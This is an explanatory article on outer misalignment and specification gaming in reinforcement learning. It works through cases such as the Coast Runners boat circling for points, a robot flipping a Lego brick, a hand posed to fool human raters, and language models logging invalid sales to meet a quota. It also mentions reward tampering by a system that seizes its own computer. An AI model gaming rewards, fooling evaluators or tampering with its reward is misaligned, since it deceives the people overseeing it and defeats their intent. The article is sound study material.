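# Outer misalignment in reinforcement learning: specification gaming and reward hacking from Coast Runners to MONA's unit tests

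## What outer misalignment means in reinforcement learning

Outer misalignment is a failure in which a trained system competently does something its designers did not want and still scores well under the reward they trained it on. AI safety researchers use the term mostly for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designers choose the reward, and if it can rise while the outcome they wanted stays the same or gets worse, training may produce a system that is very good at the wrong task. Engineers have seen this problem for years in video games and simulated robots, and since late 2024 in language models that write software.

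### How reinforcement learning works

Sutton and Barto, in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, explain the setup with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The part of the robot that learns and decides is the agent. Everything the agent cannot change at will is the environment, including the office, the battery and the robot's own arm. At each step the agent receives a state, which is the information it has about the environment, in this case only whether the battery is high or low. It then picks an action. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, drive home and recharge. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The robot gets 1 for each can it collects and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

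The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The can robot's whole policy would fit in a table with two rows. In a language model, the policy is the entire neural network, and an action is a piece of text.

Training aims at more than the next reward. It tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one game or one trip through a maze. Designers often count later rewards for less, by means of a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

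G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a can that the robot collects on its third step adds 0.81 to the return instead of 1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic. Small choices like this change what the agent learns. Suppose a designer gives a robot a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 on every other step, without discounting. Escaping after ten steps then produces the same return as escaping after ten thousand, so training doesn't favor a faster escape. A reward of −1 for every step inside the maze would give faster escapes a higher return.

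The agent tries actions, some of them new to it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to a high return become more likely and actions that led to a low return become less likely. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct. The method is appealing because the designer needs to know only how to score a result, not how to achieve it. But this also causes problems, because the algorithm learns from a record of states, actions and rewards, and the designer's purpose enters that record only through the rewards. If the agent earns one point by doing the job and another through an accident of the scoring, the algorithm cannot distinguish the two.

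### What designers want and what they pay for

Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess agent only for winning. If the designer also rewarded it for taking the opponent's pieces, it might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

The designer's intent, the true reward and the proxy reward are distinct. The intent is what the designer wants, and it may exist only in the designer's head. The true reward scores how well the agent's behavior meets that intent, but the agent does not train on it. The proxy reward is the number that the training code computes and the algorithm maximizes. Skalse and colleagues drew this distinction between the proxy and true rewards in a formal treatment in 2022, and *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) applies it to a small simulated task with a deliberate gap between the two rewards,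 so that a remedy's effect on the gap can be measured exactly.

Designers often have no choice but to train on a proxy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. To complete the game, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface, which is called Ascension. A program can easily detect Ascension, but it happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for Ascension would have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore usually train on the game's own score, which goes up when the agent kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

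In NetHack the true reward was available but useless for training. For other tasks, nobody can write down the true reward. Dharna and colleagues give the example of keeping a suitably polite tone in conversation. Designers may then train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to predict how good an output is, and use its predictions as the reward. The reward model is also a proxy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a reward model that associates length with quality, so a language model trained with it learns to write long explanations.

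A proxy can differ from the designer's intent without being faulty. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent with limited time, computing power or information sometimes gets closer to the designer's goal when it trains on a different one. In their example from nature, people cannot directly assess the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution gave them a liking for certain flavours. This guides them tolerably well, though less well in surroundings unlike those of their ancestors. A proxy is faulty when it rewards a particular behaviour that the designer did not want.

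### Outer and inner misalignment

The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* bases a test on this. A policy is trained until it earns high reward, then observed in a test environment without further training. It may act incompetently because its skills did not carry over, or it may competently do what people wanted. If it competently does something nobody wanted, the type of failure depends on how the original reward function scores that behaviour. A high score means outer misalignment, also called reward misspecification, and a low score means inner misalignment, also called goal misgeneralization. "Outer" refers to the training signal, which comes from outside the policy, and "inner" to what the policy has learned to pursue.

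"Competent" here means, roughly, that the behaviour looks like the successful pursuit of some goal. The word can't mean "earning high reward", since an inner-misaligned policy earns little, or "desirable". Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make this precise in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by comparing how likely an agent's path through the test environment would be under policies that pursue some reward and under policies that nobody has optimized for anything. By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low and the goal-directed explanation is, on average, more likely.

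Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then tested the trained agent with the coin in random places. It still dodged the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had led to the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

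The training reward gives nothing for a run that misses the coin, so it would have scored the failure correctly if the situation had come up in training. Two experiments reduced the failure by changing the training levels while keeping the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level.

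Such an agent's score does not fall to zero, because an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it on many runs. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The 3.63-point difference may reflect only practice at avoiding monsters and lava.

An agent with outer misalignment can earn a high reward without doing what its designers intended. In the game Coast Runners, a boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race scored higher than human players did. A system can have both outer and inner misalignment, as markovial, Pace and Dakara note in *Outer Alignment*, and researchers still disagree about borderline cases.

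### Specification gaming, reward hacking and reward tampering

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of its examples is a student who gets credit for right answers on a homework assignment and copies them from someone else. Specification gaming can occur wherever a person or program optimizes for a stated objective. In reinforcement learning, the specification covers the reward, any extra rewards along the way and the training environment itself. A simulated robot that exploits a bug in the physics is therefore gaming its specification, because the designer wrongly assumed that the simulator would behave like the real world.

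A solution can be unexpected without being specification gaming. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that was so unconventional some players suspected an operator's mistake. AlphaGo won the game. The designers wanted a program that wins at Go, and the reward matched that goal, so Krakovna and colleagues place the move at the desirable end of a spectrum of novel solutions, with specification gaming at the other end.

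Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the specification is a reward used in reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues divide it by where the flaw lies. In the first kind, the scoring rule rewards the wrong behavior, and the fix is a different reward. In the second, the rule is reasonable but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge, and the fix is a better environment. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment specify the task together. The can robot can illustrate both kinds. If it learned to tip a can out of its bin and collect it again for another point, the flaw would be in the scoring rule, which doesn't forbid this. If it trained in a simulator where a bug made cans appear from nowhere in one corner, and it learned to stand there, the flaw would lie more in the simulator than in the rule of one point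 per can.

Some specification gaming happens after training is over. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) asked language models to record confirmed sales on the last day of a quarter, with a quota that the valid sales could not reach. A model that logged invalid sales to meet the quota had gamed its specification, though no reward was shaping its behavior at the time. They count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and the evaluation scores it highly, and they note that some writers also call this reward hacking. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms and then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking, so readers have to check which sense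 a paper uses.

Reward tampering means interfering with the process or device that produces the reward. Sutton and Barto place the computation of the reward outside the agent and beyond its power to change at will. That holds for an agent in a sealed simulator, but Krakovna and colleagues observe that in the real world a reward function is stored on a computer and a person's preferences are in their head, and an agent may be able to influence either. Their extreme example is a very advanced system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. A milder one is a traffic system that makes its users' preferences easier to satisfy by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. The can robot would be tampering if it altered the counter that tallies its cans, but not if it tipped out a can and picked it up again, because the counter would still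 be working as built.

How the terms overlap depends mostly on how one classifies reward tampering. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about a training method of that name, treats it as a special case of reward hacking. The terms then nest, since reward hacking is itself one way to game a specification. *Outer vs inner misalignment* instead puts tampering in its own category, because the test of scoring the behaviour by the original reward can give two answers. The agent receives a high reward after tampering, but an intact copy of the reward function might score the same behaviour very low.

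### Why reward hacking differs from overfitting

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from overfitting by cause, though people sometimes use the terms as synonyms. Overfitting is a failure to generalize, in which the policy does well in the conditions it trained on and badly in the conditions where people use it. Reward hacking comes from a misspecified reward, and it can happen even when the policy generalizes perfectly.

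If the can robot learned its tipping trick in one office and could tip out and re-collect cans just as well in a hundred others, its return would be equally high in all of them. The usual check for overfitting compares performance on familiar and unfamiliar examples, and this policy would pass it. A robot that had overfitted would have memorized where the cans stood in the first office, and its return would drop in the second. Training the can robot in more offices would probably make its trick more robust.

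The CoinRun agent's problem is a generalization failure, though a narrower one than ordinary overfitting. The agent could still run and jump skillfully in the new levels, but it did not pursue the intended target.

Testing a policy on new levels won't reveal a hack if the evaluators score it with the training reward, because the policy has learned to increase that reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward.

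### Three questions for any case

To identify outer misalignment, we compare what the designers rewarded with what they wanted, and check whether the undesired behaviour scored higher than the desired behaviour. This check has to use the reward function as it stood during training, since designers usually patch a reward once they have seen it fail, and the patched version will score the undesired behaviour lower.

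In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Running past the coin scored lower, so an agent that did this was showing inner misalignment. In NetHack, the designers rewarded points but wanted Ascension, so the misalignment was outer. Dharna and colleagues do not claim that killing monsters on the early levels earns more than a completed game, and the diagnosis does not depend on it. Ascension was so far beyond the agents that training hardly ever had a completed game to reinforce. In practice, training could only favor either staying near the top or making a real attempt to go deeper, and staying near the top evidently earned enough points to win out.

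## Coast Runners and the boat that never finished the race

The best-known case of outer misalignment comes from Coast Runners, a boat racing game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in a short OpenAI blog post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, on 21 December 2016. OpenAI had recently begun experimenting with Universe, its software for training and measuring AI agents, and Coast Runners was one of the games it used.

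Most people who play Coast Runners see the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for comparing reinforcement learning systems on racing games.

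The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

Clark and Amodei also make the stronger claim that circling scored more than a boat can score by completing the course in the normal way. This matters more for the diagnosis than the 20 percent lead over human players, who might have been bad at collecting targets. If circling beats even the best ordinary race, then the reward was higher for the undesired behaviour than for the desired one, which makes Coast Runners a clearer case of outer misalignment than NetHack.

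The evidence is thin, though, because the post came without a paper on the experiment, training curves or details of the algorithm. Clark and Amodei don't give the scores behind the 20 percent, the number of training runs or the number of people who played. Readers can reasonably believe that a trained agent did this, but they can't tell whether it happened in every run or in one of fifty, or how long, if at all, the agent raced properly before it found the lagoon.

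### How later accounts changed the story

Many writers have retold the case, and several get details wrong. The most consequential error concerns the reward. The points for targets were the game's own score, which OpenAI adopted because it seemed a fair stand-in for racing. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2020 post for DeepMind, call these points a shaping reward, meaning an extra reward that designers give along the way to make a task easier to learn. They write that it changed the optimal policy to going in circles. A reader would conclude that somebody first rewarded the boat for finishing and then added points for targets, but Clark and Amodei don't describe this.

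If the target points had been added to a reward for racing, OpenAI could have deleted them and kept the racing reward. In the experiment that Clark and Amodei describe, the target points were the only reward, so deleting them would have left the agent with none.

Broadview Press' 2025 teaching case, *Case Study*, correctly describes the scoring function as built into the game. It also calls Coast Runners an Atari game, while the text description of OpenAI's screenshot calls it a web game.

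Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) write in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that the boat lost every race. Clark and Amodei report only that the agent could get a high score without finishing the course. Losing every race is a natural inference, since a boat circling in a lagoon can't win, but nobody published a record of races lost. Everitt and colleagues also set the boat's true reward at 0, which is a modelling choice. They say the true reward could be based on the boat's final position or its time, depending on what the designers intended.

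The boat's behaviour occurred in a training experiment on a game, and Clark and Amodei call it harmless and amusing. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists the case as Incident 65, with the statement that OpenAI "developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed OpenAI", and an automatic classifier has filed it under "post-deployment". The record dates the incident to 22 December 2016, a day after the post came out, so the date doesn't show when the boat ran.

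### Why circling can pay better than racing

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a scoring rule of this type can favour the lagoon. Suppose each target is worth one point, the course has 30 targets and a good run takes three minutes. A boat that hits every target and crosses the finish line earns 30 points. If a boat in the lagoon hits three targets in each 15-second circle, it completes 12 circles in three minutes and earns 36 points, 20 percent more.

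| Behaviour over three minutes (invented numbers) | Points | Finishes the race |
|---|---|---|
| Races and hits all 30 targets | 30 | Yes |
| Circles every 15 seconds, three targets each time | 36 | No |
| Circles every 20 seconds, three targets each time | 27 | No |

The racing boat earns a point every six seconds and the circling boat earns one every five. The last row shows that if the targets took a little longer to reappear, so that each circle lasted 20 seconds, the boat would manage only nine circles, and the same training on the same score would favour racing. The break-even point is 18 seconds per circle. So whether the score worked as a measure of racing would depend on a timing detail that the game's makers presumably chose with human racers in mind.

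An obvious fix is to add a bonus for finishing. In the example, a bonus of 7 points would be enough, since racing would then earn 37. But this assumes the game stops after three minutes. If a boat that hasn't finished can keep circling for five minutes, it earns 60 points, and the bonus would have to exceed 30. To set the bonus correctly, the designer would need to know how fast the loop earns points and how long it can last, and a designer who knew that much would probably have removed the loop.

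### Rewards that cannot pay for a loop

Researchers had run into the same problem almost two decades earlier. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed towards the goal, and heading away from it cost nothing. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward for about half of each circle, while it was heading towards the distant goal, and lost nothing on the way back.

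This really was a shaping reward, since the researchers had added it to help the agent learn. The following year, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policies are best. Let R be the original reward and F the extra reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state. The extra reward is potential-based if

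F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. The potential works much like height on a hillside, where the agent gets paid for climbing and has to pay the money back when it descends. The theorem is that if F has this form, every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and vice versa. Ng and colleagues prove a converse too. Any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

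To see what this does to loops, take γ = 1 and let the agent go from state A to B, then to C and back to A. The extra rewards add up to

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Around a loop of any length, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the extra rewards sum to zero. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) start from this property as a way for a designer to avoid rewarding cycles.

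With γ below 1, the intermediate potentials cancel over a whole path, so the discounted extra rewards over n steps from s₀ to sₙ add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. Without discounting, the theorem also assumes that every episode eventually ends and that the final state has the same potential however the agent got there.

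Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the theorem with a bicycle on a line of four positions. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for the final step to the goal at the right. To get it there faster, a designer adds 3 points for each step to the right. A step to the right then earns 2 points and a step to the left still loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point on each round trip between two neighbouring positions and scores more the longer it delays reaching the goal.

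Klassen then gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step right still gains the extra 3 points, but a step left now loses 3. A round trip therefore loses 2 points in total, the same as without the added rewards. The bicycle still gets extra reward for moving toward the goal but can no longer accumulate it by going back and forth. Klassen also shows that the identity behind the proof holds for any policy, so potential-based rewards preserve nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

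The points in Coast Runners fail this test. After one full circle in the lagoon, the boat is back where it started and the three targets are standing again, but the score has gone up. Potential-based rewards could not produce this gain, because they cancel out around a loop. The reappearing targets cause the problem. If each target had stayed down after the first hit, the boat could not have returned to the same state and would have had nothing to collect on its second circle.

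But the theorem alone would not have fixed OpenAI's setup, because it guarantees only that adding F doesn't change which policies are optimal under R, and Coast Runners had no R for racing. OpenAI would first have needed a reward for finishing. It could then have added a potential, such as the boat's distance along the course, so that going backwards lost whatever going forwards had gained.

Choosing a good potential is also hard. Klassen points out that the ideal potential, the return the best policy would earn from each state, would make learning easy, but designers know it only after solving the task. They have to approximate it, for instance by the distance to the goal. Many don't use potentials at all. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, an empirical study of a simulated humanoid learning to run, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied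 on simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee.

### The boat race on a grid

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the Coast Runners problem on a small grid where they could measure it properly. The boat should travel clockwise around a track, moving one cell at a time. Some cells have arrows, and the boat earns 3 points whenever it enters one in the arrow's direction. It loses 1 point on every step, and an episode lasts 100 steps.

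The agent trains on these points, but Leike and colleagues also compute a performance score that the agent never receives. It measures the boat's clockwise progress around the track, minus any counterclockwise movement. This score represents the true reward, which OpenAI never wrote down for Coast Runners.

The loophole is to step backwards off an arrow cell and then forwards onto it again. These two steps gain 3 points and lose 2, so over 100 steps the boat gains about 50 points while making almost no progress. Leike and colleagues say that an agent can get the same reward this way as by driving around the track. The real Coast Runners was worse, because the undesired behaviour scored higher. But even a tie is a fault, because the reward then doesn't favour laps and the agent will probably learn whichever behaviour is easier.

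"AI Safety Gridworlds" reports training two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each with 20 random seeds. The worst quarter of the runs were discarded, mainly because A2C was sometimes unstable. Both algorithms learned to collect a high reward but did poorly on the hidden score. In the paper's word, the boats "dither" instead of completing the race. Dithering takes only two moves to discover, which may explain why the algorithms learned it rather than completing the race, which earns the same reward.

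This is better evidence than the original post in several ways. Leike and colleagues published their code, tested two algorithms with repeated runs, and measured the gap between the reward and what they wanted. But they put the loophole there on purpose, so the experiment can show that ordinary algorithms will exploit a loophole within reach, but not how often designers leave one by accident. The OpenAI case is still better evidence on that question.

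Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the fault is that the reward is not potential-based. That is true, but making the arrow rewards potential-based would not be enough. If the potential depends only on which cell the boat is in, a complete lap earns nothing, just like going back and forth, because both return the boat to the cell where it started. The designer would still need a separate reward for finished laps, and could then use a potential to guide the boat through each one.

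### What might have stopped the boat

Clark and Amodei recommend careful reward design and propose three lines of research: learning from demonstrations, human feedback and transfer from other games. They did not test any of these on Coast Runners, so their claims about how the boat would have behaved are predictions.

Everitt and colleagues explain why a remedy has to give the agent information that the score lacks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it and observing its score. If that score is too high, nothing the agent sees elsewhere will contradict it. A boat that sees only points therefore can't tell whether its designers want it to circle. Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about the extreme case, in which both the true reward and the errors in the observed reward could be anything. They measure an agent by its regret, which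 is the true reward it misses out on compared with an agent that knew the facts from the start. In this setting, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum possible regret, so making an agent more intelligent helps very little by itself.

Demonstrations supply some of the missing information. An agent that learns by imitating people doesn't need a specified reward, and since the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, the agent would too. This would probably have worked for Coast Runners. But an agent that only imitates has no particular reason to race better than the people it copies, and those people have to be racing, since a player who cared only about points might also have gone to the lagoon. Some methods use the demonstrations to infer a reward, which the agent then maximizes, but Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may systematically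 misread what a person's actions imply.

People can give feedback by rating whole episodes or by sharing control with the agent while it plays. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of feedback might have kept the boat from circling. That is plausible because the failure was easy to see, and anyone who watched the burning boat circle a lagoon for a minute would have rated it badly. Feedback is less reliable when the fault is subtle or when people have rated too few examples. Leike and colleagues caution that agents can still game a learned reward that is slightly wrong.

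Under the transfer learning proposal, an agent would train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for the new one. Finishing is the goal of most racing games, so the agent would prioritize it in Coast Runners too, much as a human newcomer does. Clark and Amodei raise two objections to their own idea. An agent trained on many games with a small penalty for leaving the road may treat leaving the road as a minor problem in a setting where it is dangerous. And if a neural network infers the reward, it may assign high rewards to strange situations that correspond to no sensible goal, and an agent that maximizes the reward might end up in those situations. The method also depends on the other games having better scoring than Coast Runners. If most of them also rewarded hitting targets, the agent would learn to treat that as the goal of racing games.

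Everitt and colleagues study another approach, quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among options whose observed reward is high enough, rather than always choosing the highest. If the score from a decent race had counted as high enough, the boat would have had less reason to stay in the lagoon. But this helps only when the options that deserve their high reward far outnumber those that don't, and designers often won't know whether that is true.

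The simplest fix is to reward the boat for finishing, an idea Broadview Press raises as a question for students. Clark and Amodei don't explain why OpenAI hadn't done so. An untrained agent rarely finishes the race, just as it rarely achieves Ascension in NetHack, though finishing should be far easier because people routinely do it. OpenAI may have used the game's existing score partly for convenience, since a reward for finishing would have taken extra work.

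### Whether the agent did its job

One can also argue that nothing was wrong with the agent. OpenAI trained it to maximize the score, and it outscored human players. On this view, OpenAI's only mistake was to put the game in a benchmark for racing.

Krakovna and colleagues accept part of this argument. Researchers who develop learning algorithms want agents that can achieve whatever objective they are given. When they test an algorithm on Atari games, they want to know whether it can solve hard problems, and it does not matter whether it uses a loophole. Specification gaming is then a good sign, because the agent has found a solution that nobody showed it. But it is a problem for someone who wants a boat to finish a race or a robot to stack blocks. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the gaming to the misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the algorithm, and they conclude that aligned agents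 need good reward design as well as good algorithms.

Leike and colleagues consider a similar complaint about their gridworlds, that it seems unfair to judge an agent by a score it cannot see. They ask how the boat should know that stepping back and forth is not an equally valid way to earn points. They reply that the unfairness is deliberate. Real reward functions are likely to contain mistakes, so they want agents that follow the spirit of an objective, and they suggest that learning the reward from people might produce such agents.

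The defence of the agent correctly places the fault in the reward function. Clark and Amodei also blame the reward function, starting with their title, and the term "outer misalignment" implies the same. But the bad benchmark still matters, because OpenAI wanted to use it to compare learning systems. Judged by the score, a boat that circled in flames would have ranked above a boat that raced well, so a researcher who kept the highest-scoring algorithm would have selected for the wrong skill. The score would not have revealed the problem, because it was also the training reward.

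Better algorithms won't necessarily make the problem go away either. Leike and colleagues contrast a faulty reward with difficulties such as an unfamiliar level. An agent earns more reward by learning to cope with unfamiliar levels, so training encourages it to do so, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. Krakovna and colleagues add that when a specification is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may come closer to the intended result than a strong one, because it can't find an intricate solution that exploits the error. A less capable agent in Coast Runners might never have learned to time its hits on the three targets, and might have earned most of its points by following the course.

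## The catalogue of specification gaming, from the flipped Lego block to the grasping hand

The Coast Runners boat is one entry in a much longer list. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a short blog post that linked to a spreadsheet of similar cases. Several people already kept their own lists, including the writer Gwern Branwen and the researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan. Krakovna merged these lists into one table and asked readers to send in missing examples.

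She concedes in the post that specification gaming is a somewhat vague category, and she limits the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A boat that circles a lagoon for points qualifies, but one that just races badly would not. Besides reinforcement learning, the list covers evolutionary algorithms, which produce many variants of a design, score each one with a fitness function and build the next generation from the best. About 25 entries come from evolutionary methods or artificial-life simulations, so they are specification gaming but not reward hacking.

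The list began with about 30 examples, and Krakovna and colleagues reported around 60 in April 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet that was online in April 2024, has 62. The oldest entries concern Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that earned points by falsely listing itself as the author of valuable items. In the newest, from 2021, an agent rewarded for the forward speed of a simulated cheetah caused a numerical overflow.

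Most rows cite an original source, so readers can check the one-line description against what the researchers reported. In the five cases below, reading the original often changes the diagnosis of what went wrong.

### The flipped Lego block

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time, to do this. At first the agent received a reward of 1 whenever the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. It learned nothing, because an arm moving at random almost never grasps a brick and stacks it.

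The researchers therefore added shaping rewards for the intermediate stages. In one version, the agent earned 0.125 when its fingers were close to the first brick, 0.25 when that brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked. The 0.25 was a reward for grasping because, as Popov and colleagues note in their table of rewards, the brick can only be that high if the arm is holding it.

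While Popov and colleagues were designing these rewards, one agent flipped the brick over and collected the grasping reward without grasping anything. They explain that the program had used the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues add that it measured the height of the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick turns over.

Krakovna and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is to describe an outcome completely. In their account, the rule asked only that the bottom face of the red block be high while the arm was not touching the block. They name two missing conditions:

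1. The top face of the red block must be above its bottom face. This rules out the flip.
2. The bottom face of the red block must line up with the top face of the blue one. This rules out a red block that is upright and high enough but resting on something else.

Even the longer rule has gaps. A red block that rested on the blue one without locking onto its studs would satisfy it. So might a block that fell off a moment later, if the program checked only once. A designer who wanted to rule out both cases would need a third and a fourth condition.

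But the original experiment doesn't quite fit this lesson. Popov and colleagues already had an outcome reward given only for stacked bricks, and the only problem they report with it is that the agent couldn't learn from it. The mistake was in a shaping reward. The program gave these rewards at every step on which the condition held, so with the published values a stacked brick earned four times as much per step as a flipped one. If those values applied when the arm learned its trick, stacking already earned more than flipping, and the agent flipped the brick because that was the behavior it could discover. NetHack agents stayed on the early levels for much the same reason.

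Popov and colleagues observed two related failures. One agent gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Another held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the agent received the stacking reward.

They also found a way to train without shaping rewards. They started each episode at a random point along a successful attempt by an agent that could already do the task. Some episodes then began with the brick nearly in place, so the agent could learn from the simple reward for stacked bricks. The drawback is that this method requires a person or an earlier agent that can already stack the bricks.

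### The hand in front of the camera

If the outcome is hard to describe, designers can learn a reward from human judgements instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this with comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and either picks the better one, calls it a tie or says that they can't compare the two.

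A neural network, the reward model, then has to explain these choices. It assigns a predicted reward to every moment of a clip. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of these predictions over the two clips. The model's probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the network gives a 73% probability that the person will choose clip 1. Training penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2, so a less probable choice changes the network more. Only the difference between R₁ and R₂ matters, so the zero point of the learned reward is arbitrary.

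An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards, while the person compares new clips of the policy as it improves. To save the person's time, the system trains several reward models and shows the person the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differ most. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

The method can work very well. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but they found the resulting backflip much less elegant.

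The same post describes a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object. People watched it on video and provided the reward. The robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

The error came from the human judgements. On a flat image, a hand in front of an object can look just like a hand around it, so people presumably preferred clips in which the hand hovered in the right place. A reward model that gave those clips a high reward would have predicted the human choices correctly. The policy then maximized that reward, as designed. Training only had to reinforce the hand positions that people rated highly. The agent did not need to know that anyone was watching, although OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators.

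Christiano and colleagues had allowed for a different kind of human error by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This turns the probability P into 0.9P + 0.05, so the 73% in the example above becomes 71%. The adjustment keeps an occasional slip from affecting the reward model too much. It doesn't help against an optical illusion, because people who see the same misleading image will tend to make the same mistake. A thousand more comparisons from that camera would probably have made the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

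OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. It did not need to change the learning algorithm or the method for fitting the reward model.

A reward model can also go wrong when every human choice is right. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips covered only part of what makes good play, and the policy then moved into situations they did not show. Collecting new comparisons during training would correct this, but it would not have corrected the grasping hand, because people would have judged the new clips from the same camera angle.

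The evidence for the grasping hand is slight. OpenAI describes it in a few sentences and an animation, without saying how many runs ended this way or how many comparisons people had made. Krakovna and colleagues cite Christiano and colleagues' paper as the source, but the case doesn't appear in it.

### The walker that slid along the ground

The walker example has an even weaker source, a 2019 video called *AI Learns to Walk* from the YouTube channel Code Bullet. The creator wanted a simulated figure to walk, but it folded its legs under itself and slid across the screen on its side. Neither Krakovna and colleagues nor the spreadsheet gives the scoring rule, which presumably rewarded distance or speed.

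The two accounts differ on how the figure moved. Krakovna and colleagues write that it hooked its legs together, which a real robot might also manage. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, it pushed one leg into the other, and a quirk in the physics engine, Box2D, produced "phantom forces" that moved it along, which couldn't happen with a real robot.

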